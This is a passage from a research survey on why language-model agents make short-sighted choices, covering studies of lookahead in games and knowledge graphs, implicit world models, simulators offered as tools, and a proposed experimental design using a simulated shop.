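Each kind of evidence partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. If deep lookahead were shaping the verdicts, the full-tree rule should have predicted the moves better than it did. If that rule did badly only because the trees were uneven, putting back the deeper paragraphs might have had more effect. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that these models make little use of their written lookahead in this game, though they cover only one game and nobody appears to have replicated them.

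### Why a model might ignore its own lookahead

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons, which could all be true. One is that models can't pass values back through the tree. To choose B in the example, a model has to find the reply worth −4, identify it as the opponent's best, and assign that value to A, although the relevant sentences may be far apart in a long text. In this version of the planning explanation, models look ahead but don't use the results to choose a move.

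The transformer architecture seems to permit some tree search. *Internal Tree Search Execution in Transformers* describes transformers constructed to run simple searches by themselves, including depth-first search, which follows one branch before trying the next. But these constructions don't show that ordinary training produces such searches, and following branches in order is easier than comparing the best replies in each. In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) treat written reasoning as a search tree flattened into text and try to improve the reasoning by making the tree's structure explicit. If a model's moves began to depend on deeper replies once its reasoning had this explicit structure, that would support the idea that it had been losing track of its position in the tree.

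Models can use some of what they write. In the parity task that Xu and colleagues studied, probes could read the answer only after the model had finished counting in writing. Each step of counting needs only the previous total, but a game requires the model to compare several branches, and it may fail at that comparison.

Another possibility is that models learn shortcuts, such as responding to the most obvious threat on the board. This is also a failure to plan when choosing a move, but training may be the cause. If reacting quickly to threats wins often enough, training that rewards only the result does little to favour slower methods. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding models for using deep lookahead, because longer reasoning won't help if the model doesn't act on it.

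Finally, they suggest that models are right to give their lookahead little weight. If each further move makes a mistake in the imagined board more likely, a model may do better by ignoring distant moves. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that a planner with an inaccurate model of its environment can benefit from a shorter horizon. This is a mild form of the causal-model explanation, in which the model has learned the rules but can't reliably predict where a sequence of moves will lead.

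That is plausible here, because the models saw the board as a line of letters and digits and had to work out where the pieces were. A simple program counted about 18 squares mentioned per response, but the human annotator found only about 6 moves under consideration, so the models spent much of their reasoning reading the board. If they distrust their lookahead for good reason, rewarding them for using it could make them play worse until their predictions improve.

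A learned goal that undervalues the future is the least likely explanation, since a player gains nothing in this game except by winning.

### Traps in a knowledge graph

The four-in-a-row experiments left how to look ahead up to the models, whereas Wang and colleagues used an external program to control whether future steps were simulated. Their main tasks use a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. To find where the director of a film studied, an agent could follow the link from the film to its director, and then the link from the director to a university.

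For every question, the researchers supplied a part of the graph that contained at least one route to the answer. A missing fact therefore couldn't cause a failure. They used questions from three benchmarks, CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA, and compared four ways of choosing the next link:

- The single-step method takes the link with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total scores so far.
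- Shallow lookahead simulates two steps for each option and compares the totals.
- FLARE, the researchers' own method, runs 16 simulations of up to three steps before each choice and has a language model compare the resulting routes.

They also identified traps at the first step. A trap is a link that has one of the highest immediate scores but makes the answer unreachable or much further away, when a better link is available. In the film example, a link to the university where the director shot a scene might sound relevant to the question but not help reach the answer. The table gives averages across the three benchmarks.

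| Method | Average step of first error | Chose a trap first | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1.6 | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 2.0 | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Shallow lookahead | 2.8 | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 3.2 | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE raised accuracy over the single-step method by 11 to 12 percentage points on each benchmark, averaged over four language models and two agent frameworks. Llama-3.1-8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with the single-step method in five of six comparisons and almost tied in the sixth. The single-step method gained almost nothing from a larger token budget, so extra computation alone doesn't explain FLARE's advantage.

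Wang and colleagues then fixed the first step for every method. When that step was a trap, all the methods failed, which is unsurprising because some traps cut off the answer altogether. When it was a correct link, they performed about equally well, which suggests that lookahead helps mainly by improving the first choice. But the routes are short, typically one or two links in WebQSP and two to four in CWQ, so the first choice is a large part of the task.

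Three mathematical results accompany the experiments. The first is the proof that a greedy policy can earn nothing where a large reward is available. The second extends this to beam search. Suppose the beam keeps eight routes, and the first step offers nine decoys that each score 1 and a correct option that scores 0. The search drops the correct option before reaching the reward behind it, and a wider beam fails in the same way if there are enough decoys to fill it.

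The third result is that one step of lookahead can be enough to find that reward. One step of lookahead means counting the reward for the present step and the next one, which is a depth of 2 in the earlier formula for an agent's choices. With a depth of 1, the agent still couldn't tell the decoys from the correct option.

A deeper search can fail too if the reward lies just beyond it. For an agent that counts d steps in a task of T steps, there are environments where it loses at least

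R × ⌊(T − 1) / (d + 1)⌋

compared with the best policy, where R is the largest reward for one step and the half-brackets mean rounding down. An agent that counts three steps in a task of 21 can miss five of the largest rewards. All of these results concern worst cases, so they don't indicate how often real tasks are like this.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning is greedy by definition

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning isn't planning, but this follows partly from how they define reasoning. They treat a reasoning agent as greedy from the outset, and their single-step method is greedy by design. They didn't test whether a model reasoning freely about the whole route would also choose greedily. They also selected the traps for their high immediate scores, so a method that follows those scores was bound to choose many of them.

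The researchers' own results include a case that doesn't fit the definition. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. That is a difference of less than one task in the 200 they sampled. They classify the trained agent's lookahead as partial, but a model that reasons in text can apparently do about as well as one with an external search program, at least after suitable training.

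The four-in-a-row study is better evidence about reasoning in general because its models could write anything. They wrote some lookahead, which a strictly greedy reasoner wouldn't do, but mostly chose moves as if they hadn't. The short-sightedness that Wang and colleagues assume may therefore fairly describe how some models choose, even though their graph experiments can't establish it.

The graph experiments show that lookahead improves choices when a program forces its use. Their remaining weakness is that lookahead also supplies information, because the simulations show where a link leads, while the single-step method rates the link by its immediate appeal. The gain could come from comparing possible futures or just from learning more about the graph, as with the simulated users in *CollabLLM*. An agent that is only offered a simulator faces a different test, because the agent must decide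 whether to use it.

Problems other than short-sightedness also caused failures. The researchers read 50 failed attempts for each method on each benchmark. Most failures of the single-step method and beam search began with a wrong step that looked promising. With FLARE, these failures became much less common, and a larger share of the remaining ones came from looping or stopping too early.

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available, and the graph study's were especially weak, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. Newer models may use their own lookahead better. The graph experiments also told the search program exactly where every step leads. A shop agent can't predict its customers that exactly, and if it overestimates how many will come in December, all 16 of its simulations could contain the same error.

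## Experiments on causal world models

Looking further ahead helps only if an agent can predict, at least roughly, what its actions will do. According to the causal-model explanation, the shop agent can't, so it holds the sale without knowing that the discount will empty the shelves. Researchers have tested this idea in two main ways. Some examine what models learn about a small world when trained only on sequences from it, and others offer an agent a simulator that predicts the effects of its actions.

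### What would count as a causal world model

A language model can generate the claim that clearance sales bring in cash and use up stock just by repeating its training text. Better evidence of a causal world model would be a correct prediction about an action or situation that the text doesn't describe, such as cutting the price of torches by 15% in a week when a delivery is late. Researchers need to know the true result to check the prediction, so most of these experiments use games, street maps and simulators.

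Learning from text can also mislead a model about causes. Suppose many shops that hold clearance sales close soon afterwards, because failing shops hold sales to raise cash. A good predictor of text should learn P(closure | sale), the probability of closure given that a sale took place. The shop agent needs P(closure | do(sale)), the probability of closure if the agent decides to hold a sale. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* argues that language models learn the first from passive text, whereas a world model takes the action as an input and is therefore better suited to estimating the second. It also acknowledges that a world model trained only on passive records can learn false causes.

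Richens and colleagues proved that an agent's choices can indirectly reveal its causal knowledge, but their theorems apply only to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals. The experiments below test causal knowledge more directly.

### Valid directions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), asked whether a model that predicts sequences well has learned the world that produced them. They studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In a city, for example, the state is the current intersection and the destination, and each turn leads to a new intersection. A model has recovered such a world if, after any sequence of moves, it can generate all the valid continuations and no others.

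Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the structure of the world if its next-token predictions always include every valid token and no invalid ones. But a model can predict valid next tokens almost perfectly without representing the world at all. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep going until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, whatever the state of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

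They therefore use two tests of longer continuations. In the compression test, two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two routes end in different places, and the model should identify the continuations that are possible from only one of them, even if the difference appears only several turns later.

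Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers they trained on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi rides, covering 4,580 intersections. The models predicted a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But the map implied by their predictions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The researchers found similar incoherence in models trained on the board game Othello and on logic puzzles.

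Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, report that an ordinary next-token model on the same benchmark produced a valid route to the destination 99.3% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, only 11% of the continuations the model generated after one route had a probability above 1% after the other.

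The detour test comes closest to testing causal knowledge, because the model must deal with actions it wouldn't have chosen. When Zhong and colleagues replaced 1% of the model's preferred turns with other legal turns, its success rate fell to 69%. Training the model to predict several tokens ahead raised the rate only slightly. Teoh and colleagues' next-token model handled detours better, perhaps because it had learned from random routes, which include more of the unusual turns that a detour requires. The two studies may also have forced detours at different rates.

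These results are good evidence that a model trained to predict the next token can make excellent predictions without learning a coherent world model. They are weaker evidence about commercial language models, which learn from far more varied text than a list of turns.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and some of the same colleagues later proposed a test that is closer to how people use large models. They point out that people adapt such models to new tasks, so testing a model on a single task can miss what it has learned. Their "inductive bias probe" repeatedly fits a model to small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed world, then examines how it extrapolates. Suppose a taxi model learns from a few examples to predict the rent at the end of a route. If it represents intersections properly, it should predict the same rent for two routes that end at the same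 corner.

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar and colleagues, 2025) is part of the case in favour of next-token training. It gives the attention mechanism a causal interpretation and tests it on Othello and chess. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) groups this paper with others that look for states or causal structure in trained transformers. Finding such structure does not rule out an incoherent map, because a model could represent most moves correctly and still make enough mistakes to fail after a detour.

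### Rules that a planner can use

Núñez-Molina and colleagues set a more practical standard. They asked whether a separate planning program could use what a transformer had learned to solve problems that the transformer had never seen. They describe actions in STRIPS, a long-established format for planning problems that lists what each action requires and what it changes. For a robot hand that stacks blocks, the action "stack A on B" has these rules:

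- **Required:** the hand is holding A, and nothing is on B.
- **Becomes true:** A is on B, the hand is empty, and nothing is on A.
- **Becomes false:** the hand is holding A, and nothing is on B.

The transformers learned from sequences of actions, without being given these rules. Each action had a label for whether it was possible at that point. This is a form of next-token prediction, because predicting which actions are possible means predicting which tokens can come next.

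To extract the rules, the researchers added artificial test actions that are possible only when a particular fact is true, such as "nothing is on B". After each step of a training sequence, they checked which of these tests the trained transformer predicted to be possible. These predictions showed the state of the world as the model represented it, and the researchers derived the rules from how that state changed between steps. They then passed the rules to a standard planner.

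On the larger versions of five tasks, such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels, two conventional transformers judged nearly all the training sequences correctly. They judged every action correctly in only 24–58% of sequences up to four times as long. However, the planner solved 98–100% of new problems using rules extracted from the same transformers with short sequences, compared with 0–32% when the rules were extracted with long sequences.

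The conventional transformers had therefore learned each action's effects well enough for a planner to use, but they lost track of the state when they applied that knowledge over many steps. An agent with this problem could appear to lack a causal model even though a researcher could extract a good one from it. A third transformer, with a form of attention that favours the most recent relevant action, did well on long sequences too. It had the same training objective, so the objective alone doesn't explain the failure.

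The training data was much more informative than ordinary text. About half the actions in each training sequence were impossible and labelled as such, whereas a shop's records don't list the orders a supplier would have refused. The test actions also indicated which facts mattered. The experiment is good evidence that sequence prediction can produce usable causal rules, but it doesn't show that a language model learns such rules about shops. A conventional planner did all the planning, so the experiment didn't test whether the transformers could plan with their own rules.

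### Offering agents an exact simulator

If short-sighted choices come only from missing causal knowledge, supplying that knowledge should correct them. In the most direct test so far, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator they could call before acting (*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*).

The main experiments used four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a way through a three-dimensional scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto target squares in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the task's environment, so its predictions were correct. Calling it showed the agent up to three images of an action's outcome without changing the real environment.

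The researchers tested nine models that can interpret images, under three conditions. The agent either wasn't told about the simulator, could choose to use it, or was told to simulate every action before taking it. The table gives average success rates over the four tasks. The second column shows how often a model called the simulator at least once when using it was optional.

| Model | Attempts with a call | No simulator | Optional | Required |
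|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Six of the nine models scored four to eight percentage points lower when they could use the simulator. The two GPT-5 models gained one or two points, which could easily be chance because each model attempted each problem only once per condition. Requiring models to use the simulator lowered every model's average, although GPT-5 made no call in about a tenth of its attempts despite the instruction.

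These averages don't show one case where the simulator seems to have helped. GPT-5 crossed the frozen lake 77% of the time without the simulator, 89% when it was optional and 91% when it was required. But the same model did worse at navigation and with the robot arm when it had to simulate.

Qian and colleagues also tested the idea on questions about pictures, using a video generator as the simulator. Most models hardly ever called it, and GPT-5 never did. Access to it changed average accuracy by at most one percentage point. These results are weaker evidence about causal knowledge because the generated images sometimes contained errors.

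### How the agents misused it

To find out what went wrong, Qian and colleagues compared attempts with and without the simulator. They read 60 cases to define categories and then had GPT-4o classify the rest. GPT-4o agreed with them about the main cause in 82% of the original 60 cases.

In the four agent tasks, the simulator hurt more often than it helped. It helped mainly by improving plans and the agent's understanding of its situation. In the cases where it hurt, agents repeated the same actions, kept revising their plans without making progress, or misread the simulated result. On the picture questions, models tended to use the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made, and a vague request could produce an image that seemed to support a wrong answer. Qian and colleagues suggest having agents simulate several possibilities and compare them instead.

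They also found that attempts with more calls succeeded less often, and they interpret repeated calls as a sign of confusion. This is plausible, but an agent may also make more calls because a problem is hard, so the pattern doesn't show that the calls caused the failures.

The limit on turns probably accounts for some of the drop in performance when agents had to use the simulator. An agent had at most 15 turns per attempt, and in the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulation uses up a turn just as a real action does. When GPT-4o-mini had to use the simulator, it made an average of 12.3 calls in 14.4 turns. That left about two turns for real actions, so its 4% success rate is unsurprising. The researchers say the number of steps didn't differ meaningfully between conditions, but in their figures GPT-5's average rose from 7.7 steps without the simulator to 11.3 when it was required.

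### What failing to benefit shows about causal knowledge

If the shop agent tried both options in an exact simulator, saw that the sale would leave it short of stock in December and held the sale anyway, missing causal knowledge couldn't be the only cause of its choice. The agent might have failed to compare the two outcomes, or it might have given December too little weight.

Many of the agents that Qian and colleagues tested called the simulator, and they had plenty of room to improve. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every attempt and performed worse. This suggests that missing causal knowledge was not the only cause of the failures in these tasks. It doesn't show that the agents had good causal models of their own. The turn limit also makes the size of the drop a poor measure of how badly they used the predictions.

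An agent's reluctance to call the simulator is weaker evidence. The agent may not check because it wrongly believes a sale will have no effect on December, in which case its mistake does come from missing causal knowledge. It may also have had little practice with such tools in training. Even an agent that does call the simulator has to choose which actions to try, and it will learn nothing about restocking if it simulates only the sale.

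None of this applies if the researcher gives the agent the predicted result of every option without using up any turns. A bad choice then can't come from failing to ask for a prediction. The required condition in Qian and colleagues' study meets this standard only partly, because the agent still picks what to simulate and uses turns to do it. The investment prompts that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used are closer, since they stated when each investment would pay out. Small models still often chose one that paid out too late, though several frontier models didn't.

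The knowledge-graph experiments by Wang and colleagues also fit this distinction, since accuracy rose when a program ran the simulations for the model. Models may therefore be able to use predictions when something else organises the lookahead, but fail when they have to organise it themselves. This is a reasonable guess and not a finding of either study, because the tasks and models were different.

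Qian and colleagues didn't test Claude or Gemini, and GPT-5 was the strongest model they used. More recent agents have had more training with tools and may decide better when to simulate. The researchers expect training to help, and suggest rewarding an agent for useful and varied simulations while penalising excessive calls. If that worked, the agent's failure to use the simulator would be partly a result of its earlier training, even though the immediate problem was in its planning.

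### Training agents to predict the results of their actions

Another way to supply causal knowledge is to train the agent to make the predictions itself. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) does this without rewards. The agent tries actions in an environment and learns to predict the states that follow. This is meant to give it a rough model of the environment, so that it doesn't need a separate simulator or the extra computation of planning with one. The method starts from expert demonstrations so that the agent also explores situations that arise late in a task.

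This kind of experiment helps separate the explanations because it adds knowledge of consequences without adding a reward for good long-term results. If the shop agent learned to predict its stock levels and then began to restock, that would be evidence that its goal already included results in December. If its predictions became accurate and it still held the sale, its planning or its learned goal would be a more likely cause of the short-horizon behaviour.

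The method's other forms of training make this inference harder. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* also has agents reflect on their own poorer actions and trains them on the resulting explanations. These explanations contain judgements about what the agent should want as well as information about what its actions did. Expert demonstrations can likewise teach an agent to restock without teaching it why. A gain in long-run performance would therefore support the causal-model explanation most strongly if the two agents being compared had seen the same demonstrations and differed only in that one had also been trained to predict future states.

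How far ahead an agent predicts also matters. An agent that learns to predict the next state will learn that a sale reduces today's stock. To predict the stock in December, it has to chain many such predictions, and small errors in each can add up. Zhong and colleagues tested a related idea on the Manhattan routes by training a model to predict its own later activations as well as several later tokens. With predictions up to eight tokens ahead, success after detours rose only from 71.6% to 73.3%, so most of the incoherence in the model's map presumably remained.

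### Whether the training objective prevents a world model

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* blames next-token prediction itself and treats text as an incomplete record of what happened in the world. The same sentence can describe many situations, so a model can't always work out which one occurred, and more text may not settle it. Text also rarely records exact quantities. Thousands of articles may mention that a shop cut its prices, but few will include how many units it sold the next day. The paper accepts that language models represent some facts about objects and places, but argues that the training objective doesn't force these representations to be causally consistent.

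Its evidence is one case study, a new two-player game called FLUX. The board is a row of five numbers: 2, 1, 3, 1 and 2. On each turn, a player doubles one number or halves it, rounding down, and any number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the total goes above 20. If neither has won by move 15, the Shrinker wins when fewer than three numbers remain and the Amplifier wins otherwise.

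A language model first turned the written rules into a working simulator. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent in that simulator and had it play 200 games against each of three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The trained agent won 79% of the games and the language models won 11%. The researchers attributed the remaining 10% to invalid moves.

The paper attributes the gap to the trained agent's access to an explicit world model, but that agent had also practised for 30,000 games with a reward for winning. The language models had only the rules. The result therefore can't show how much of the gap came from the world model and how much from a suitable objective and a lot of practice. The trained agent had stored a value for each action in each position it had met. During these games, it chose the action with the highest value and didn't use the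 simulator to plan.

The first step of the experiment gives some evidence against the paper's view. A language model converted the rules into an accurate program, so it could state what every move does. If the models that played the game could do the same, their difficulty was in applying the rules during play. The paper makes a similar point and attributes this difficulty to the lack of a continuously updated record of the state. But every prompt displayed the current row, so a player could choose a good move without remembering the earlier ones.

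The paper's other results suggest that the problem was more basic than a short horizon. As the Amplifier, the language models won 10–16% of their games against the trained agent. Random moves won 10.5%, and a hand-written rule that looked only one step ahead won all 1,000 of its games. Beating this opponent as the Amplifier therefore required very little lookahead, and the language models may have lost because they misread the row or added it up wrongly.

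## Experimental designs that could separate the explanations

Most experiments on short-horizon behaviour change more than one thing at once. A simulator, for example, supplies both causal facts and lookahead, and rewarding later turns changes the model's objective but also teaches it how users respond. A cleaner experiment would give the same agent planning, a causal model or a longer-term objective, one at a time, and record which one changes its choice. Several research groups have built parts of this experiment, but nobody appears to have run all of it on one model.

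### One choice under six conditions

Each trial uses a new simulated shop that runs for ten weeks. In the first week, the agent chooses between a clearance sale, which earns more that week, and restocking, which usually earns more over all ten weeks. A fixed rule, described in the prompt, then runs the shop for the other nine weeks, so the value of restocking doesn't depend on how well the agent would manage the shop later.

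The researchers vary how much the prompt tells the agent about consequences:

- **Nothing added:** the prompt describes the shop, its stock and the two options.
- **Probabilities:** the prompt also gives the true transition probabilities, which are the chances of each level of sales and stock next week, given this week's stock and price.
- **Probabilities and outcomes:** the prompt also lists the average cash and stock that each option leads to in every later week.

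At each level, half of the prompts also state the long-run goal, for example that the owner wants the highest total profit over ten weeks. This makes six conditions.

The outcomes must be added to a prompt that already states the probabilities, because outcomes convey information about the probabilities indirectly. If a prompt states that restocking will bring in more money by week ten, the agent can infer that customers will come. If the researchers compared that prompt with one that had nothing added, a rise in restocking could mean either that the agent hadn't worked out the consequences or that it hadn't known about the customers. When both prompts contain the probabilities, they give the agent the same causal facts and differ only in whether the consequences are already worked out.

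When the prompt states the outcomes, the choice resembles a question about whether to take money now or later. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use such questions to separate preference from effort, attention and planning.

### Reading the pattern

The figures in this table are invented. They give the share of shops in which each of three imaginary agents restocks when restocking earns more over the ten weeks.

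| What the agent lacks | Long-run goal | Nothing added | Probabilities | Probabilities and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Not stated | 30% | 35% | 80% |
| Planning | Stated | 33% | 40% | 90% |
| Causal knowledge | Not stated | 30% | 76% | 80% |
| Causal knowledge | Stated | 33% | 85% | 90% |
| A long-run goal | Not stated | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| A long-run goal | Stated | 82% | 86% | 90% |

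Giving the probabilities to the agent that lacks planning raises its restocking rate by only 5 to 7 percentage points. Adding the outcomes raises it by another 45 to 50, and stating the goal adds 3 to 10. With the outcomes, the agent restocks in 80% of shops even if the prompt never mentions the long run, so its objective already seems to include later weeks. But it may also have lacked the causal facts that the probabilities supply, because an agent that can't plan gains little from them either way.

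If the agent lacks causal knowledge, its performance jumps when the prompt adds the probabilities. If it lacks a long-run goal, its performance changes little with the added information but greatly when the prompt states the goal. An agent that lacks both planning and a long-run goal might stay near 30% in every condition except the last, which provides both the outcomes and the goal. Testing one kind of help at a time would not detect this combined deficit.

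The researchers also need enough shops. With 200 in each condition, the difference between 30% and 35% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it could easily be chance. About 700 in each condition would reduce the margin to 5 points. The jump from 35% to 80% would be clear with far fewer shops.

### Retraining the same model

The six conditions can show what changes an agent's choice, but not how training produced that choice. To find that out, researchers would train two copies of the same base model on the same shops, with the same number of updates. One copy would be rewarded for the takings from one turn (a week), and the other for the takings from all ten turns.

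Telling the agent what someone wants doesn't reveal what it learned to favour in training, so a stated goal can't replace this comparison. If the agent restocks after reading the goal, it may be obeying an instruction that conflicts with its learned goal, or it may have cared about later weeks all along without realising that they counted. If it still holds the sale, it may be ignoring the instruction or unable to plan.

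Instructions also work unevenly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) told three open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B, what to value, then estimated what they valued from their choices in games. When the models were told to value only the environment, their average estimated weight on it was 0.99 out of 1 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but 0.42 in a game about a shared resource. Part of the gap may come from the method, since protecting the resource in the second game can also earn a player more money.

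Training on the longer reward can also teach a model that restocking is profitable without changing the weight it gives to the future. The researchers can reduce this problem by putting the true probabilities in both copies' training prompts. They should also test both copies in unfamiliar shops, including some where the sale is better over ten weeks. A copy that has only learned a habit of restocking will wrongly restock in those shops.

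Both copies then go through the six conditions. If the one-turn copy holds the sale even with the outcomes in its prompt, while the ten-turn copy restocks, the reward span has probably changed their learned goals. If the one-turn copy restocks as soon as it reads the outcomes, its learned goal already extended beyond its one-turn reward, which Carlsmith argued can happen. In that case, the longer reward must have helped the ten-turn copy in some other way, perhaps by teaching it to plan.

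### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also test whether the model encodes the later outcome and whether it uses it. To test encoding, they would train a probe on the model's activations just before the choice to predict how much money each option will have made by week ten. That amount has to vary independently of the first week's takings, or the probe could succeed by reading the takings. To test use, they would copy in activations from a shop where restocking fails and see whether the model switches to the sale.

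A second probe, trained to read the transition probabilities, would help distinguish missing knowledge from missing planning. A model that has the knowledge but doesn't compute its consequences should encode the chance that customers will come, but not the profit in week ten.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of each grid, then worked out the best move on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the matches may be due to chance, though, because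 an open grid often has two equally good moves out of four.

The same study shows why a negative result should be interpreted carefully. Patching one layer at the positions where the probes had worked didn't change the model's moves. Patching had an effect only when it was applied to every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the move. The probes also identified about 75% of the squares correctly before the model reasoned but about 60% afterwards, so a researcher who probed only afterwards could underestimate what the model had encoded.

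Internal tests alone also can't distinguish a short-run goal from unused knowledge. In both cases, a probe can detect the agent's prediction that the shelves will be empty, and changing that prediction doesn't change its choice. Stating the long-run goal should separate the two. If the agent foresaw the empty shelves but gave them no weight, it now has a reason to consider them, so changing the prediction should start to change its choice. If the agent can't use the prediction when choosing, stating the goal should have little effect, but writing the outcome into the prompt might help.

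### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected change in how often the agent restocks, and what researchers should find in its activations.

| Explanation | Add probabilities | Add outcomes as well | State the long-run goal | Reward ten turns, not one | Inside the model, with nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing planning | Little change | Large rise | Little change | Rise only if training teaches planning or a habit | Probes can read the facts but not the later outcome |
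| Missing causal knowledge | Large rise | Little further change | Little change | Little change in unfamiliar shops | Probes can read neither the true facts nor the true outcome |
| Short-run learned goal | Little change | Little change | Large rise if the agent follows the instruction | Large rise, including in unfamiliar shops | Probes can read the outcome; changing it has little effect until the prompt states the goal |
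| Knowledge encoded but not used | Rise if the reminder brings the knowledge into use | Rise if the agent uses outcomes it reads | Little change | Rise if training connects the knowledge to the choice | Probes can read the outcome or the facts; changing them has little effect, even with the goal stated |

Without the internal tests, unused knowledge could look like missing planning or missing causal knowledge, depending on which addition to the prompt helped.

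### Measuring abilities separately

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured models' abilities one at a time and used them to predict how well each model should do on a larger task. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement contained a random error. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it were equally accurate in the full task. A model's goal-directedness is

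(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.8 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17.4 cm. The model's score is then (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 1.8 / 2.4, or 0.75.

Most models fell short of a full score. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and longer prompts didn't explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. This looks like short-horizon behaviour over task steps, since skipping a measurement saves effort now but leads to a worse tower later.

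The score shows that a model isn't fully using an ability it has, but not why. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score badly because it can't work out how the parts of the task fit together, which would be a planning failure, although this appeared to be rare in their logs. A model might also have learned from fine-tuning to keep its answers short or finish quickly. The researchers measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, so the score can't reveal such a learned goal.

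An earlier set of tests measured discounting and planning with separate tasks. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave 35 models seven experiments from cognitive psychology. One offers a choice between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later. In another, the two-step task, a player's first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and the player then looks for treasure there. Suppose a choice leads to its less likely place and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever worked will make the same first choice again, but one who uses a model of the task will switch, because the other choice leads to that place more often.

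LLaMA-2-70 looked short-sighted in the payment test, while LLaMA-2-70-chat, a version trained further for conversation, looked far-sighted. This resembles the retraining comparison, but the chat training changed much more than the reward span. In the two-step task, telling five models to step back and identify general principles more than doubled their average measure of model-based choice. Because different tasks measured discounting and model-based choice, the results can't show whether steep discounting or weak model-based choice produced a particular short-sighted decision.

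Even the payment test may not measure a stable preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't choose the later payment more consistently as the reward for waiting grew relative to the delay.

### More recent methods

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the six conditions. Its agents shorten a list, search a tree or cross a grid. An agent may get a hint about the next step of an optimal plan, an accurate summary of the current state, or both. The researchers can also delete the earlier history, but only if the agent has the summary, much as the outcomes in the shop experiment require the probabilities. Planning hints consistently improved performance, while how much the other interventions helped depended on the task and the model.

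However, a hint about the next step is less informative than a list of outcomes. An agent can follow the hint without comparing consequences, so it might help even an agent with a short-run goal. Rakhsha and colleagues also found that agents often chose well at each step but still failed long tasks. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Testing a single choice avoids mistaking this build-up of errors for short-sightedness.

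*STOCKTAKE* (2026) compares language models with a program that receives the same observations and never sees the hidden state of the simulation. The frontier models failed mainly at choosing what to do, rather than at working out what was happening. But the program knew the true probabilities, while the models had only a description in words. Some of the gap could therefore come from missing causal knowledge, and adding the probabilities to the models' prompts would test that.

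Abels and colleagues estimate discounting and planning from the same choices. Leaving aside an allowance for random choices, the probability of an action in their model is

(1 − ω) × P(full) + ω × P(one)

P(full) is the probability of the action if the agent looks ahead to the end of the game with a discount factor of δ. P(one) is its probability if the agent considers only the present round, and ω is how often the agent does so. When δ is 0, the two probabilities are equal, so ω doesn't affect the choices and can't be estimated from them. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate preferences from decision-making.

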